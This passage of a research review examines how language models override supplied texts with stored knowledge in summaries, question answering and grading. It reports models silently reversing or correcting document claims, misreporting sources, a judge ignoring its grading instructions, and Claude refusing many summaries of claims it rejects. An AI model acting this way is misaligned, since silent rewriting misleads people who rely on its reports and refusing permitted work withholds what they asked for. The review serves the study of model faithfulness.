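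Most of this twelvefold difference arises because the summaries omit more names from the end of the article. GPT-4o left out 70.94% of the altered names from the first quarter and 95.28% of those from the last. Wikipedia articles put the essentials first, and summaries tend to favour the opening of other texts too. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries resemble the beginning of a source slightly more than its middle or end. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) found that summaries of longer documents are least faithful to the middle.

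The table shows the same recalculation for each position. All figures are for GPT-4o, and every column except the first includes only names that the output mentioned.

| Part of the text | Summary, noisy, all names | Summary, noisy | Rephrasing, noisy | Summary, model-written | Summary, model-written, names that occur once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 11.81% | 40.6% | 21.6% | 11.2% | 7.4% |
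| Middle half | 2.35% | 31.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Last quarter | 0.97% | 20.6% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 6.8% |

Among the names mentioned, the difference between the first and last quarters shrinks from twelvefold to twofold, about 41% against 21%. The difference disappears in rephrasing, which keeps most of the names.

The last column comes from a check in which the researchers excluded every entity that appears more than once, to make sure that counting only the first appearance of a repeated entity had not skewed the results. Repeated entities make up 45.8% of those in the first quarter and none of those in the last. The researchers report that the trend stayed the same, and by their measure it did, since the rate for the first quarter was still the highest. But when omitted names are also excluded from the count, position makes almost no difference.

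Repeated names could inflate the correction rate. The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers altered every mention of a repeated name or only the first. If later mentions kept the true name, a summary could have copied it from the text, and the program would have counted that as a correction. The check covers only model-written replacements, so the size of this effect on the higher rates for noisy replacements is unknown.

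The researchers also tested salience, meaning how central an entity is to the text. They had a language model summarise each original text and altered only the entities that appeared in that summary. GPT-4o's rate of harmful factuality was then 20.51%, its highest in any test. However, entities that one model includes in a summary are likely to appear in another model's summary too. GPT-4o mentioned 47% of them, compared with 17% of all the altered entities. Counting only the entities it mentioned, the rate is 43%, only slightly above the 41% for names in the first quarter of the text. With model-written replacements, it is 10%, the same as for all names.

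A summary is more likely to give a corrected version of a central name than of a minor one, mainly because it is more likely to include the central name at all. The practical risk for someone relying on the summary is still that errors about the main subject are the most likely to be silently corrected.

### Direct questions about the same texts

The question-answering results avoid the problem of omission. For each article, GPT-4.1 wrote two questions about one of the altered entities. One was open, and the other offered the true name as option A and the false name as option B. Like Longpre and colleagues, Li and colleagues kept a question for a model only if that model had answered it correctly from the unaltered text.

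With noisy replacements, GPT-4.1 chose the false name in 40.1% of the two-option questions, so it usually answered from its own knowledge instead of the text. The rate was 53.7% for GPT-4o and 56.2% for GPT-4o-mini. Among the Llama models, it fell from 70.3% to 66.4% to 54.4% as size increased. Model-written replacements again raised the rate, to 63.7% for GPT-4.1 and 83.3% for the 3-billion-weight Llama.

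The format probably encouraged correction because it reintroduced the true name. If the options were always in the same order, as the prompt template suggests, a preference for one letter could also have shifted the results.

The open questions don't show the same trend with size. With noisy replacements, the three Llama models, from smallest to largest, gave the false name 37.5%, 53.7% and 54.8% of the time, so the larger ones followed the text more. The smallest model presumably failed in other ways, such as giving a name that was neither the false one nor the true one. The paper says its pattern for size also holds in question answering, but this is true only of the two-option questions.

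The study's results by position are hard to interpret. When the altered names were in the last quarter of the text, GPT-4o chose the false option only 1.5% of the time. But the researchers preferred to ask about names that appeared in summaries, and those names are mostly near the start. So in many of these texts, the name they asked about may not have been altered, and the true name would have been the right answer.

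### Three patterns in outputs with both names

Li and colleagues read a sample of the outputs that contained both the true and the false name, and describe three mechanisms.

In error correction, the model explicitly contradicts the source's false claim. In their example, the source calls Mount Kilimanjaro the highest mountain in the world, at 8,848 metres, and the model corrects this to Mount Everest, "not Kilimanjaro". A reader can at least see that something has changed, although it isn't clear that the mistake was in the source.

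In the second pattern, the model confuses what names refer to. It may treat two names for the same thing as if they referred to different things, as when a sentence about International Business Machines becomes a statement that IBM has expanded its services "as" International Business Machines announced new ones. It may also confuse two things that share a name, as when a text about George Washington crossing the Delaware River leads to a remark that the city of Washington later became the capital.

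The third pattern is conflation, in which the model merges separate entities into one event. For example, a source says that a film starred Leonardo DiCaprio and that Brad Pitt won an award that year, and the model writes that both men starred in an award-winning film.

Only the Kilimanjaro example shows a model correcting a false statement. The other two patterns are ordinary misreadings that could also occur in a summary of an accurate text. In this experiment, they happen to leave two names in the output.

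The researchers had GPT-4.1 score a sample of these outputs from 0 to 5 for each pattern. In summaries of noisy texts, GPT-4.1's own outputs scored 2.10 for error correction, well above their scores for confused references (1.07) and conflation (1.16). The other four OpenAI models scored between 0.54 and 1.56 for error correction, and each scored at least as high for conflation. When a model wrote the replacements, confused references almost disappeared (0.33 or less), perhaps because its prompt had ruled out synonyms.

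These scores describe how the outputs look to another model, but they don't establish what caused them. Establishing that would require changing a supposed cause, for example by comparing names the model knows with names it doesn't, and seeing whether the pattern changed too. The sample is also narrow. Outputs with both names make up less than 2% of the summary results, and by definition they exclude every case of harmful factuality, where the false name is gone. A model that silently replaces a name might be doing the same thing as one that writes "Everest, not Kilimanjaro", but there is no way to confirm this from the output.

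### An instruction to use only the text

Li and colleagues then tried adding two sentences to the request for a summary on the five OpenAI models. The first was "Only use the context and knowledge in the given text." The second was an instruction not to use the model's "interior knowledge".

With noisy replacements, the instruction roughly halved the rate of harmful factuality in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 improved most, from 5.88% to below 2.5%. The researchers also report significant reductions for o1 and o4-mini, and similar effects with model-written replacements, though they show most of these results only in a chart.

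This is a useful gain for two sentences. It's similar in size to what Zhou and colleagues got from a much milder instruction in 2023, which roughly halved GPT-3.5's memorisation ratio. It also leaves about half the corrections in place, in models that had been told in plain words not to make them. (Later tests include instructions of this kind that made summaries less faithful.)

A lower rate of harmful factuality doesn't necessarily mean that summaries are more faithful. Before the instruction, GPT-4.1 mentioned 17.8% of the altered names and restored 5.88%, about a third of those it mentioned. Suppose the instruction only made its summaries shorter or vaguer, so that it mentioned 7.5% of the names. If it still restored a third of those, the rate would fall to 2.5% with no gain in faithfulness. The paper's discussion of the instruction covers only the restored names, not whether the model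 repeated the false names instead or dropped them.

The paper also doesn't report how the instruction affects factual accuracy when the texts are unaltered. Any loss of accuracy might be small, since everything the model needs to summarize a correct article is on the page, but a model that strictly avoids changing anything could also make new mistakes.

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) found a similar drawback in a related task, transcribing images of documents. When the documents contained scrambled or altered words, the models tended to correct them. Warning two small Qwen models that a document might contain such errors, and telling them to copy everything exactly and fix nothing, reduced the errors caused by the alterations by roughly 30% to 50%. On clean English documents, however, the share of wrong words rose from 0.29% to 0.66% in one model and from 0.25% to 0.34% in the other. Both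 rates are still low, but most documents are mostly clean, so a small rise in errors on clean text can outweigh a larger improvement on the few altered words.

Another possible drawback is that the model may leave out corrections the user would want. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the opposite complaint about language models, that they correct too little. The researchers wrote 300 requests with a false premise, such as one to describe the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008 (it went on sale in 2012). GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the premises when the request stood alone. The researchers then put each premise into up to ten ordinary writing tasks, with a stated purpose, a format and a hint to add nothing extra. For 89.6% of the premises it had corrected, GPT-5.1 presented the falsehood as fact in at least one of these tasks.

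That figure counts the worst of ten attempts. In a separate comparison that combined all the parts of the request, GPT-5.1 presented the falsehood as fact for 30.0% of the premises and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 4.0%. The hint to add nothing extra, by itself, raised GPT-5.1's rate from 0.7% to 12.0%.

Chen and colleagues count an answer that leaves out the false date without comment as a weak form of correction, and so as a success, while Li and colleagues treat unannounced corrections as the failure they set out to measure. They disagree because Chen's task is to describe a car accurately, whereas Li's is to summarise a text, which means reporting what it says even where it is wrong.

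A faithful summary with a separate note about the error would satisfy both. But writing that note requires stored knowledge, which the instruction forbids the model to use. If the model obeyed completely, the teacher in the Confucius example would get a faithful summary with no warning of the student's mistake.

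## One false passage in five tasks: what reliance on the text costs

Telling a model to use only the text helps when the user wants a summary but hurts when the user wants to know whether the text is true. Measuring both effects requires showing the same model the same contradiction under different requests. Sun and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

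The paper's running example is about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. Suppose a model has learned that ejected boulders made the grooves. One passage might attribute them to the gravity of Mars, and another to a dance party among tiny alien creatures. Both contradict what the model learned, but a sensible reader could believe the one about gravity.

### Plausible and implausible contradictions

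The questions came from two existing collections, ConflictQA and WikiContradict. Each question has at least two answers, and each answer has a passage that supports it. For each model, the researchers started with about 13,700 questions and kept only those on which it consistently accepted one answer and rejected the others. This left 7,250 questions for GPT-5.2, 6,217 for Qwen2.5-7B and only 177 for OLMo2-7B. Because the models were tested on different questions, comparisons between them are rough.

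The plausible contradiction is the real passage supporting an answer the model didn't choose, and it may be true. For example, one question asks for the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. One passage says that many residents fish, and another says that many work in fields such as IT, medicine and trading. If a model's answer is fishing, the second passage counts as the contradiction, whichever passage is right.

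For the implausible contradiction, GPT-4o rewrote the passage that agreed with the model to contradict common knowledge or logic. In one example, the US Navy starts using the Whitehead torpedo in 1752, with a design bought from the French during the war of independence. The prompt told GPT-4o to avoid anything resembling science fiction, so the alien dance party is probably more absurd than most passages in the test.

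Each model then received the passages under five kinds of request:

| Task | Request | Expected answer when a passage names Mars's gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Copy out the sentence that answers the question | The sentence about gravity, word for word |
| Text only | Answer only from the passage | Mars's gravity |
| Own knowledge | Ignore the passage and answer from your own belief | Ejected boulders |
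| Combined | Use both the passage and your own knowledge | Both explanations |
| Two passages | Answer from one passage about gravity and one about boulders | Both explanations |

In every task except copying, the model chose from four options and could pick more than one.

### Copying

Contradictions did little harm to copying. Compared with a passage that matched the model's knowledge, a plausible contradiction changed the open models' scores by −3.7 to +11.8 points, and an implausible one raised the scores of all five by 2.8 to 19.9 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that an absurd sentence is easier to pick out because it differs so clearly from the model's knowledge.

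The scores can't rule out small corrections, though. F1 gives credit for partial overlap between the output and the expected sentence, and no open model matched that sentence exactly more than 1.9% of the time. Under the usual word-by-word version of F1, a model that copied a twelve-word sentence but changed "gravity" to "boulders" would still score about 92%. Unlike the older copying task with the misspelled "prios", this one wasn't designed to detect a single changed word.

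### Choosing between the text and stored knowledge

The next table gives each model's percentage accuracy when the prompt specified which source to use. The paper shows GPT-5.2's text-only scores only in a chart.

| Model | Text only: agreeing passage | Plausible | Implausible | Own knowledge: agreeing passage | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
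| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 11.9 | 31.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | – | 89.2 | 33.7 | 71.8 |

In the text-only task, every model did worse when the passage contradicted what it knew. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with its knowledge. Sun and colleagues call this the largest gap of any model, but their detailed results show larger ones for Qwen2.5-7B (36 points) and Qwen2.5-14B (46 points). Their conclusion that a stronger model doesn't remove the problem still holds.

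Not all of these lost points are overrides. A wrong answer could be the model's stored one or either of the two other options, and the paper doesn't report these separately for this task. OLMo2-13B seems to have had trouble with the task itself, since it scored only 25.9% even when the passage agreed with its stored answer, about what random guessing among four options would give.

The opposite failure, following the passage when told to ignore it, was larger. When the prompt told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own belief, its accuracy was 89.2% if the passage agreed with that belief, 33.7% if the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% if the contradiction was implausible. In the Phobos example, the model would often replace the boulders with Mars's gravity in its answer, but would much less often replace them with the dance party.

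GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% just after an agreeing passage had stated the expected answer, so the figure doesn't measure what the model knows without help. Without a test that leaves the passage out, we can't tell how much of the fall comes from losing that help and how much from being misled. "Accuracy" here also means agreement with the model's earlier answer, whether or not that answer is true. The questions have more than one defensible answer, so a model may have good reason to report a different belief after reading a credible passage. This could explain why GPT-5.2 did so much worse here than GPT-5.5 did when told to use its own knowledge against single false sentences.

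For the open models, the two halves of the table can also show whether the instruction had any effect. Suppose a model ignores the instruction and gives the passage's answer with probability $x$ and its stored answer with probability $y$ in both tasks. It can't give both answers at once, so

$$x + y \leq 100\%$$

Its text-only score is then $x$ and its own-knowledge score is $y$, and the two can't add up to more than 100%. For Qwen2.5-14B with a plausible contradiction, they add up to 70.2 + 25.7 = 95.9%. Of the ten combinations of an open model and a kind of contradiction, only Qwen2.5-7B with implausible passages exceeds the limit, at 105.1%. In the other nine, the instruction may have changed some answers, but these scores alone don't show that it did.

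Sun and colleagues also checked the trend on questions that three of the models always answered correctly when given an agreeing passage. Their published figures look like running averages across the columns. For example, OLMo2-7B has 100, 50, 33.3 and 25 in three of the four tasks, as a score of 100 followed by three zeros would give. If so, undoing the averaging puts Mistral's own-knowledge accuracy at about 27% with a plausible contradiction and 50% with an implausible one. These figures are close to Mistral's main results, which supports their claim that the trend holds for answers the model gives reliably.

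### Reporting both answers

A model could avoid silent correction by reporting the passage's explanation and then its own. Two of the tasks called for this, but the open models rarely did it. When the contradiction was plausible and the prompt asked them to combine the passage with their own knowledge, they gave exactly the two expected answers in 0% to 2.1% of cases. When they had a passage for each answer, the rate was 0.2% to 10.2%, even though the prompt asked for a response that reflected all the passages, including any contradictions.

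The main results hide this because they use F1 again. If a model names one of the two right answers and nothing else, everything it said is correct (precision 1) but it has given only half of what it should (recall 0.5). Its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 on two passages when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6 when it was implausible. It could have got both scores without ever naming two answers, and the paper gives no exact-match rate, so readers can't tell whether it did name two.

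All six models scored higher on the pairs with an implausible passage. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that models don't simply rely more on plausible text. But the evidence is weak, because the score measures whether a model gave both answers, not which passage it relied on.

### Stronger instructions

To see whether firmer wording would help, the researchers gave Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B three versions of the instructions. The weak version began "Try to answer based on", the neutral one asked for an answer "based only on" the chosen source, and the strong one began "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". These are Mistral's scores:

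| Wording | Text only: agreeing passage | Plausible | Implausible | Own knowledge: agreeing passage | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 43.7 | 57.8 | 53.2 | 47.9 | 18.5 | 36.5 |
| Neutral | 44.8 | 57.5 | 57.9 | 46.6 | 15.3 | 37.5 |
| Strong | 46.4 | 53.9 | 54.2 | 55.1 | 23.1 | 47.0 |

The strong wording helped Mistral answer from its own knowledge, but didn't make it follow contradicting passages more often than the neutral wording did. With plausible passages, the strong wording did slightly worse. It also lowered OLMo2-7B's average over all tasks and passages to 30.8, compared with 44.5 for the neutral wording and 45.2 for the weak wording.

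Sun and colleagues conclude that wording changes the absolute scores but not the pattern across passages. Their figures for the text-only task contradict this. Mistral did better here with contradicting passages than with agreeing ones, the reverse of the main experiment. Its score with plausible contradictions was also about twice as high as in the main experiment (57.5% with the neutral wording, compared with 28.5%), although the main prompt had also told it to answer only from the context. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The wording experiment also leaves out GPT-5.2, so it can't show whether a firmer instruction would have narrowed that model's 31-point gap.

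### Added reasons and repeated passages

People are often more willing to believe a surprising claim if it comes with a reason. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite each plausible contradiction to explain why its answer was right and the model's answer was wrong. For Kodimunai, one sentence about IT and medicine became a paragraph on how rising education and nearby cities had drawn residents away from fishing. The rewritten passage adds new claims as well as reasons, and it states its conclusion more firmly than the original.

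| Model | Text only: plausible passage | With added reasons | Own knowledge: plausible passage | With added reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5 | 42.2 | 18.4 | 6.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 11.9 | 7.4 |
| OLMo2-13B | 16.0 | 20.2 | 31.6 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 | 57.4 | 48.5 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.2 | 85.5 | 25.7 | 4.1 |

On average, the added reasons raised text-only accuracy by about 8 points and lowered own-knowledge accuracy by about 14. They made the passage more persuasive even when the prompt told the model to ignore it.

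The rewritten passages were also longer, so the researchers tried repeating the original passage to about the same length. They report that repetition improved the text-only task about as much as the reasons did, or more, while reducing the models' reliance on their own knowledge less. These results appear only in a chart, but they write in the introduction that repetition does harm tasks that depend on stored knowledge.

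Repetition is an easy prompting method because a user can paste a passage twice without writing anything new or changing the model, though this doubles the processing for a long document. But its effect varies by model. In the earlier test, repeating sentences had a large effect on GPT-4 but not on ChatGPT.

A more serious limit appears when documents disagree. In the two-passage task without repetition, 37.4% of the wrong answers gave only the model's prior answer and 23.1% gave only the contradicting one. When the contradicting passage was repeated, the shares were 14.6% and 48.1%. There were fewer errors in total, but the remaining ones more often gave the repeated answer. A search system that retrieves five copies of the same press release could unintentionally have the same effect.

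### When following the text makes answers less accurate

For a factual question, the cost of following the text depends on how often the text is right when it disagrees with the model. Suppose that, among these disagreements, the text is right in a share $d$ of cases and the model in a share $m$. (Both can be wrong, so $d + m$ may be less than 1.) If a prompt moves a share $\Delta$ of the answers from stored knowledge to the text, the change in factual accuracy among the disagreements is

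$$\text{change in accuracy} = \Delta\,(d - m)$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company's handbook is right in 80% of its disagreements with the model, and the model is right in 15%. A prompt that switches 30% of the answers from the model's to the text's then raises accuracy by $0.30 \times 0.65 = 19.5$ percentage points. If the text instead comes from unreliable web pages, which are right in 35% of disagreements while the model is right in 60%, the same prompt lowers accuracy by 7.5 points.

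The formula assumes that the prompt changes right and wrong answers equally often. *ClashEval* suggests that this is too pessimistic, since models adopted true values more readily than false ones even without special instructions. But a strict prompt could make the model less selective by telling it not to judge the text at all.

The experiment by Sun and colleagues doesn't give values for $d$ or $m$, because it scores answers against the model's beliefs rather than the truth. The 2023 accuracy check on opinion prompts doesn't either, because its passages agreed with what the model knew. Someone choosing a prompt would have to estimate both shares from a sample of their own documents.

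Sun and colleagues point out that a model trained or prompted to follow its context blindly may also be easier to attack through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a document.

### Methods that make models more factual

The trade-off also runs in the other direction. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested methods meant to help a model state what it knows more accurately without changing its weights. (Bi also led the work on *Context-DPO*.) They used two Llama 2 chat models, which are now old.

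Some of the methods change the probabilities of the next token. DoLa does this by comparing the predictions of different layers in the same model, and ICD by comparing the normal model with one made to produce falsehoods. Others change the model's internal state as it runs. ITI shifts the output of attention heads in a direction associated with true statements, and TruthX changes both the attention and the feed-forward parts.

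The researchers measured factual accuracy with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They measured faithfulness by giving the model false facts and a question that required several steps. In one prompt, they stated that Stan Lee created the television show *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the US is German, then asked for the official language of the country where the spouse of the show's creator is a citizen. The model has to recall that Stan Lee's wife was Joan Lee, a US citizen, and then answer "German".

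These are the results for the 7-billion-weight model. The last two columns give the share of answers that followed the false facts after ten solved examples.

| Method | TruthfulQA score | Faithful answers | Faithful answers, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 81.3% | 82.5% |
| DoLa | 60.8% | 66.5% | 62.5% |
| ICD | 69.1% | 64.9% | 60.5% |
| ITI | 54.7% | 67.5% | 65.7% |
| TruthX | 73.9% | 32.7% | 26.5% |

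TruthX improved factual accuracy the most but also reduced faithfulness the most. With written reasoning, its rate of faithful answers fell by 56 points, or 67.9% of the original rate. (The abstract gives the largest fall as 69.7%.) ITI barely changed the TruthfulQA score, yet it lowered faithfulness by about 14 points without written reasoning.

Some of the lost points may reflect general damage to the models, because the questions take several steps and Bi and colleagues also count an answer as unfaithful if it departs from the format of the examples. To look for a more direct effect, they compared the probabilities of the words that distinguish the new answer from the old one. In the unmodified 7-billion-weight model, the new answer led by 33.6 percentage points on average. With TruthX, the old answer led by 7.6 points. We would expect this shift if the method had strengthened stored knowledge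 relative to the prompt, and formatting errors alone would not easily explain it.

Written reasoning helped the unmodified model slightly but made all four methods less faithful. The researchers suggest that the extra steps gave the modified models more chances to recall old facts. In one of their examples, the reasoning takes Stan Lee as the creator and correctly reaches the US, but then includes the claim that the country's language "is not German".

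### Bias in model judges

Many studies use a language model to grade the outputs, because a simple program can't easily score free-text answers. The grader has to compare an answer with a reference without considering whether either is true, so grading is itself a text-only task. Sun and colleagues found that the grader can fail in the same way as the models it grades.

In one example, a passage says that people can treat a toothache at home and recommends sandpaper and motor oil. The question is whether home treatment is possible, and the reference answer is "Yes". A model repeated the passage's advice. GPT-4o had been instructed to grade without checking facts or using world knowledge, but it marked the answer incorrect because the advice was wrong and dangerous.

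This case is somewhat ambiguous because the judge objected to harm as well as falsehood, so its training to avoid dangerous advice may have mattered more than its knowledge of dentistry. The answer also never explicitly said "yes".

Two people graded the same 50 answers as GPT-4o. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

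Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching grades and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.90 between the two people and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and a person. If chance agreement were 50%, the grades would match on about 95% and 89.5% of the answers, a difference of two or three answers out of 50. The paper calls the judge's agreement "significantly lower" but reports no statistical test. The examples show that this kind of bias exists, but the sample is too small to show how common it is.

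Sun and colleagues suggest that the bias may be worse in stronger models, because GPT-5.2's accuracy when answering from its own knowledge fell so steeply when the text plausibly contradicted it. But that drop shows GPT-5.2 following a text when it should have used its own knowledge, and a biased judge makes the opposite error. GPT-5.2's 31-point gap in the text-only task better supports the concern, but nobody tested the model as a judge here.

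In a study of override, a biased judge could make the tested model look less faithful than it is by marking a faithful but false answer wrong, or more faithful by accepting a silent correction because it is true. The size of the error may depend on the judge. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, false facts lowered the faithfulness score more than three times as much with one judge as with the other.

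Overall agreement with people doesn't rule this out, because a judge can agree on ordinary answers and fail mainly on false ones. Researchers would need to check a separate sample of outputs whose source contradicts the facts. Sun and colleagues avoided the problem in their main experiment by using multiple-choice answers, which a program can score. The swapped-name tests avoid it by searching for names.

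### Wordings that developers recommend

AI companies publish advice on keeping a model to a supplied text. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, written for a 2025 model, gives two versions of the instruction. The strict version tells the model to use only the supplied documents and to reply that it lacks the information if they don't contain the answer, "even if a user insists". The mixed version makes the documents the default but lets the model add basic knowledge if it is needed and "you're confident in the answer".

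The mixed wording suits questions that no document answers completely, but it relies on the model's confidence. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o was confident in its answers about places but got many of them wrong. The mixed wording would let a model like that add its own knowledge in many cases where it was wrong.

Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may go back to its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by stating that crabs are fictional. The guide suggests a much stricter remedy than OpenAI's, which forbids the model to use its own knowledge or common sense and tells it to treat anything the text doesn't mention as "completely untruthful". A model that followed this instruction could not add a note that Confucius was Chinese, and it might treat a true statement as false because the text left it out.

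The strict wording also tells the model not to infer anything. Elsewhere in the same guide, Google advises against a broad "do not infer", because the model may then fail at simple arithmetic or at connecting facts from different parts of a document. Google suggests asking instead for calculations and deductions "based strictly on the provided text" and ruling out only external information. This looks like the better starting point for summarizing a report or answering questions about it, since both require some inference. Google's *Prompt design strategies* has a shorter version that tells the model to respond "with only the text provided". In its one worked example, the model answers a question about a router by copying two sentences from the troubleshooting guide.

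The companies also disagree about where to put the instruction. Google recommends placing the most important restrictions at the end of the prompt, after the source material. OpenAI recommends putting instructions both before and after a long text, or before it if they appear only once. Both could be right, since the advice concerns different models.

Neither company publishes measurements of how well these wordings prevent override or how much they reduce factual accuracy. OpenAI says in its guide that it tested where to place instructions, but it gives no figures for this. It does give figures for other advice, reporting that three reminders raised a coding agent's software-engineering score by close to 20%.

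Later OpenAI guides contain less advice on this point. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, for the model that Sun and colleagues tested, suggests that in legal, financial and safety-sensitive work the model do a final check for claims "not grounded in context" and soften or qualify any it finds. An override may therefore remain in the answer with a "probably" added. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, for its current models, has no strict or mixed wording for supplied documents. Its closest advice is a suggested prompt for editing, which includes an instruction to "preserve the author's content and wording".

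Prompt wordings that worked on older models may not work on newer ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, OpenAI told developers to start from a fresh baseline with that model instead of reusing their old prompts. A developer who needs a model to follow its source would have to test the wording on the model they use, with some documents that contradict what the model knows and some that don't.

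## Reporting claims the model rejects: the effect of post-training

Most of the false claims in the earlier tests were harmless, such as a wrong capital city or film director. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei and colleagues also used claims that companies train their assistants not to spread, for example, that COVID-19 vaccines permanently alter human DNA. They wanted to know whether post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes a model misreport documents that contain such claims.

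### 940 pairs of documents

The documents are short research announcements, 264 words on average. Each presents one claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. Each document has two versions that differ only in the claim, which the researchers expected models to accept in one version and reject in the other. The model had to summarise the document in one sentence.

| Topic | Pairs | Example of an accepted claim | Example of a rejected claim |
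|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 386 | Infants should sleep on their backs | Infants should sleep on their stomachs |
| Facts and mathematics | 248 | The Earth orbits the Sun | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| Contested questions | 306 | The multiverse is untestable speculation | The multiverse is a scientific hypothesis |

Nearly three-quarters of the safety pairs are about stereotypes, such as the claim that people with mental illness are inherently dangerous.

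A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The main measure is the difference between the two versions:

$$\text{gap} = \text{faithful}_{\text{accepted}} - \text{faithful}_{\text{rejected}}$$

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful only to the accepted version in 311 pairs and only to the rejected version in 7. Its gap is therefore $(311 - 7)/940$, or 32.3 percentage points.

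Another language model, Qwen-2.5 32B, sorted the summaries. It could share other model judges' bias towards true answers, but in all 100 cases that five human raters checked, it agreed with the majority on whether the summary was faithful.

### Larger gaps in larger models

The researchers tested 22 checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, some of them from partway through post-training. All 22 had a gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 points. They summarised the accepted claims faithfully at least 94.5% of the time, so difficulty with the task doesn't explain the gaps. In every family, the larger finished model had the larger gap:

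| Family | Smaller model | Gap | Larger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion weights | 7.2 | 70 billion | 26.1 |
| Tulu-3 | 8 billion | 23.2 | 70 billion | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 | 7 billion | 11.6 | 32 billion | 21.0 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 10.7 | 27 billion | 13.5 |
| Aya Expanse | 8 billion | 14.3 | 32 billion | 21.1 |

Post-training also affects the gap. Tulu-3 starts from the same pretrained models as Llama-3.1 and differs only in its post-training, yet at 8 billion weights its gap is three times as large. Within the Tulu-3 family, the gap grew with size only in the later stages of post-training. After the first stage, the larger model had a slightly smaller gap than the smaller one (4.2 points against 6.3).

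The average gap was 30.7 points on safety topics, 16.8 on facts and mathematics, and −0.4 on contested questions. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that models misreport a claim only when they hold a firm contrary belief. This is plausible for the multiverse, but the contested questions also include the claim that the Armenian genocide is a disputed story exaggerated for political purposes. Models have presumably learned otherwise, and the researchers don't report testing what each model believed.

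The documents were fluent, cited a large study and stated the claim in three places. These features made models more likely to follow a false text in earlier tests with simple facts, but they weren't enough here.

### Refusals, corrections and reversals

The models with the largest gaps failed in very different ways. Claude refused to summarise 46.6% of the safety claims it rejected and silently reversed only 1.3%, stating the opposite of the text without saying so. When it rejected claims about facts and mathematics, it reported the claim and then added a correction 23.4% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3, tested just after preference training, silently reversed 46.9% of the safety claims it rejected. GPT-4o made this kind of reversal when it summarised a document which concluded that same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children. Its summary said that the study had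 found "no evidence" of harm.

A refusal doesn't replace the text with the model's knowledge, so it isn't an override. Claude's gap of 32.3 points is slightly larger than Tulu-3's 31.2 at that stage, but Tulu-3's summaries are much more likely to mislead someone who hasn't read the document.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to many kinds of request. This could weaken its use of source texts even if none of the examples concerns safety. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) points out that standard fine-tuning has the model answer from the question alone, which encourages it to use stored knowledge. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few requests in any of the three training collections it examined depended on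 a supplied text.

A model also relies more on stored knowledge after fine-tuning on many answers it already knows, according to a 2024 study by Goyal and colleagues described in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025). Adding examples with false facts can reverse this, much as swapped passages did in a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues.

### Preference optimisation

In the next stage, the training data consist of pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model to reduce this quantity for each pair:

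$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{P_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{P_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

$x$ is the request, $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ is the rejected one. $P_0$ is the model before this stage and $P_\theta$ is the model in training. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly differences from $P_0$ count. The quantity falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

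The DPO formula doesn't refer to truth or to a source text. If the training pairs mark a faithful summary of a dangerous claim as the worse answer, DPO makes such summaries less likely. Zahraei and colleagues propose that this happened, though they don't report how many such pairs the training data contain.

Some models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The table shows the gap after each stage:

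| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3, 8 billion weights | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3, 70 billion | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
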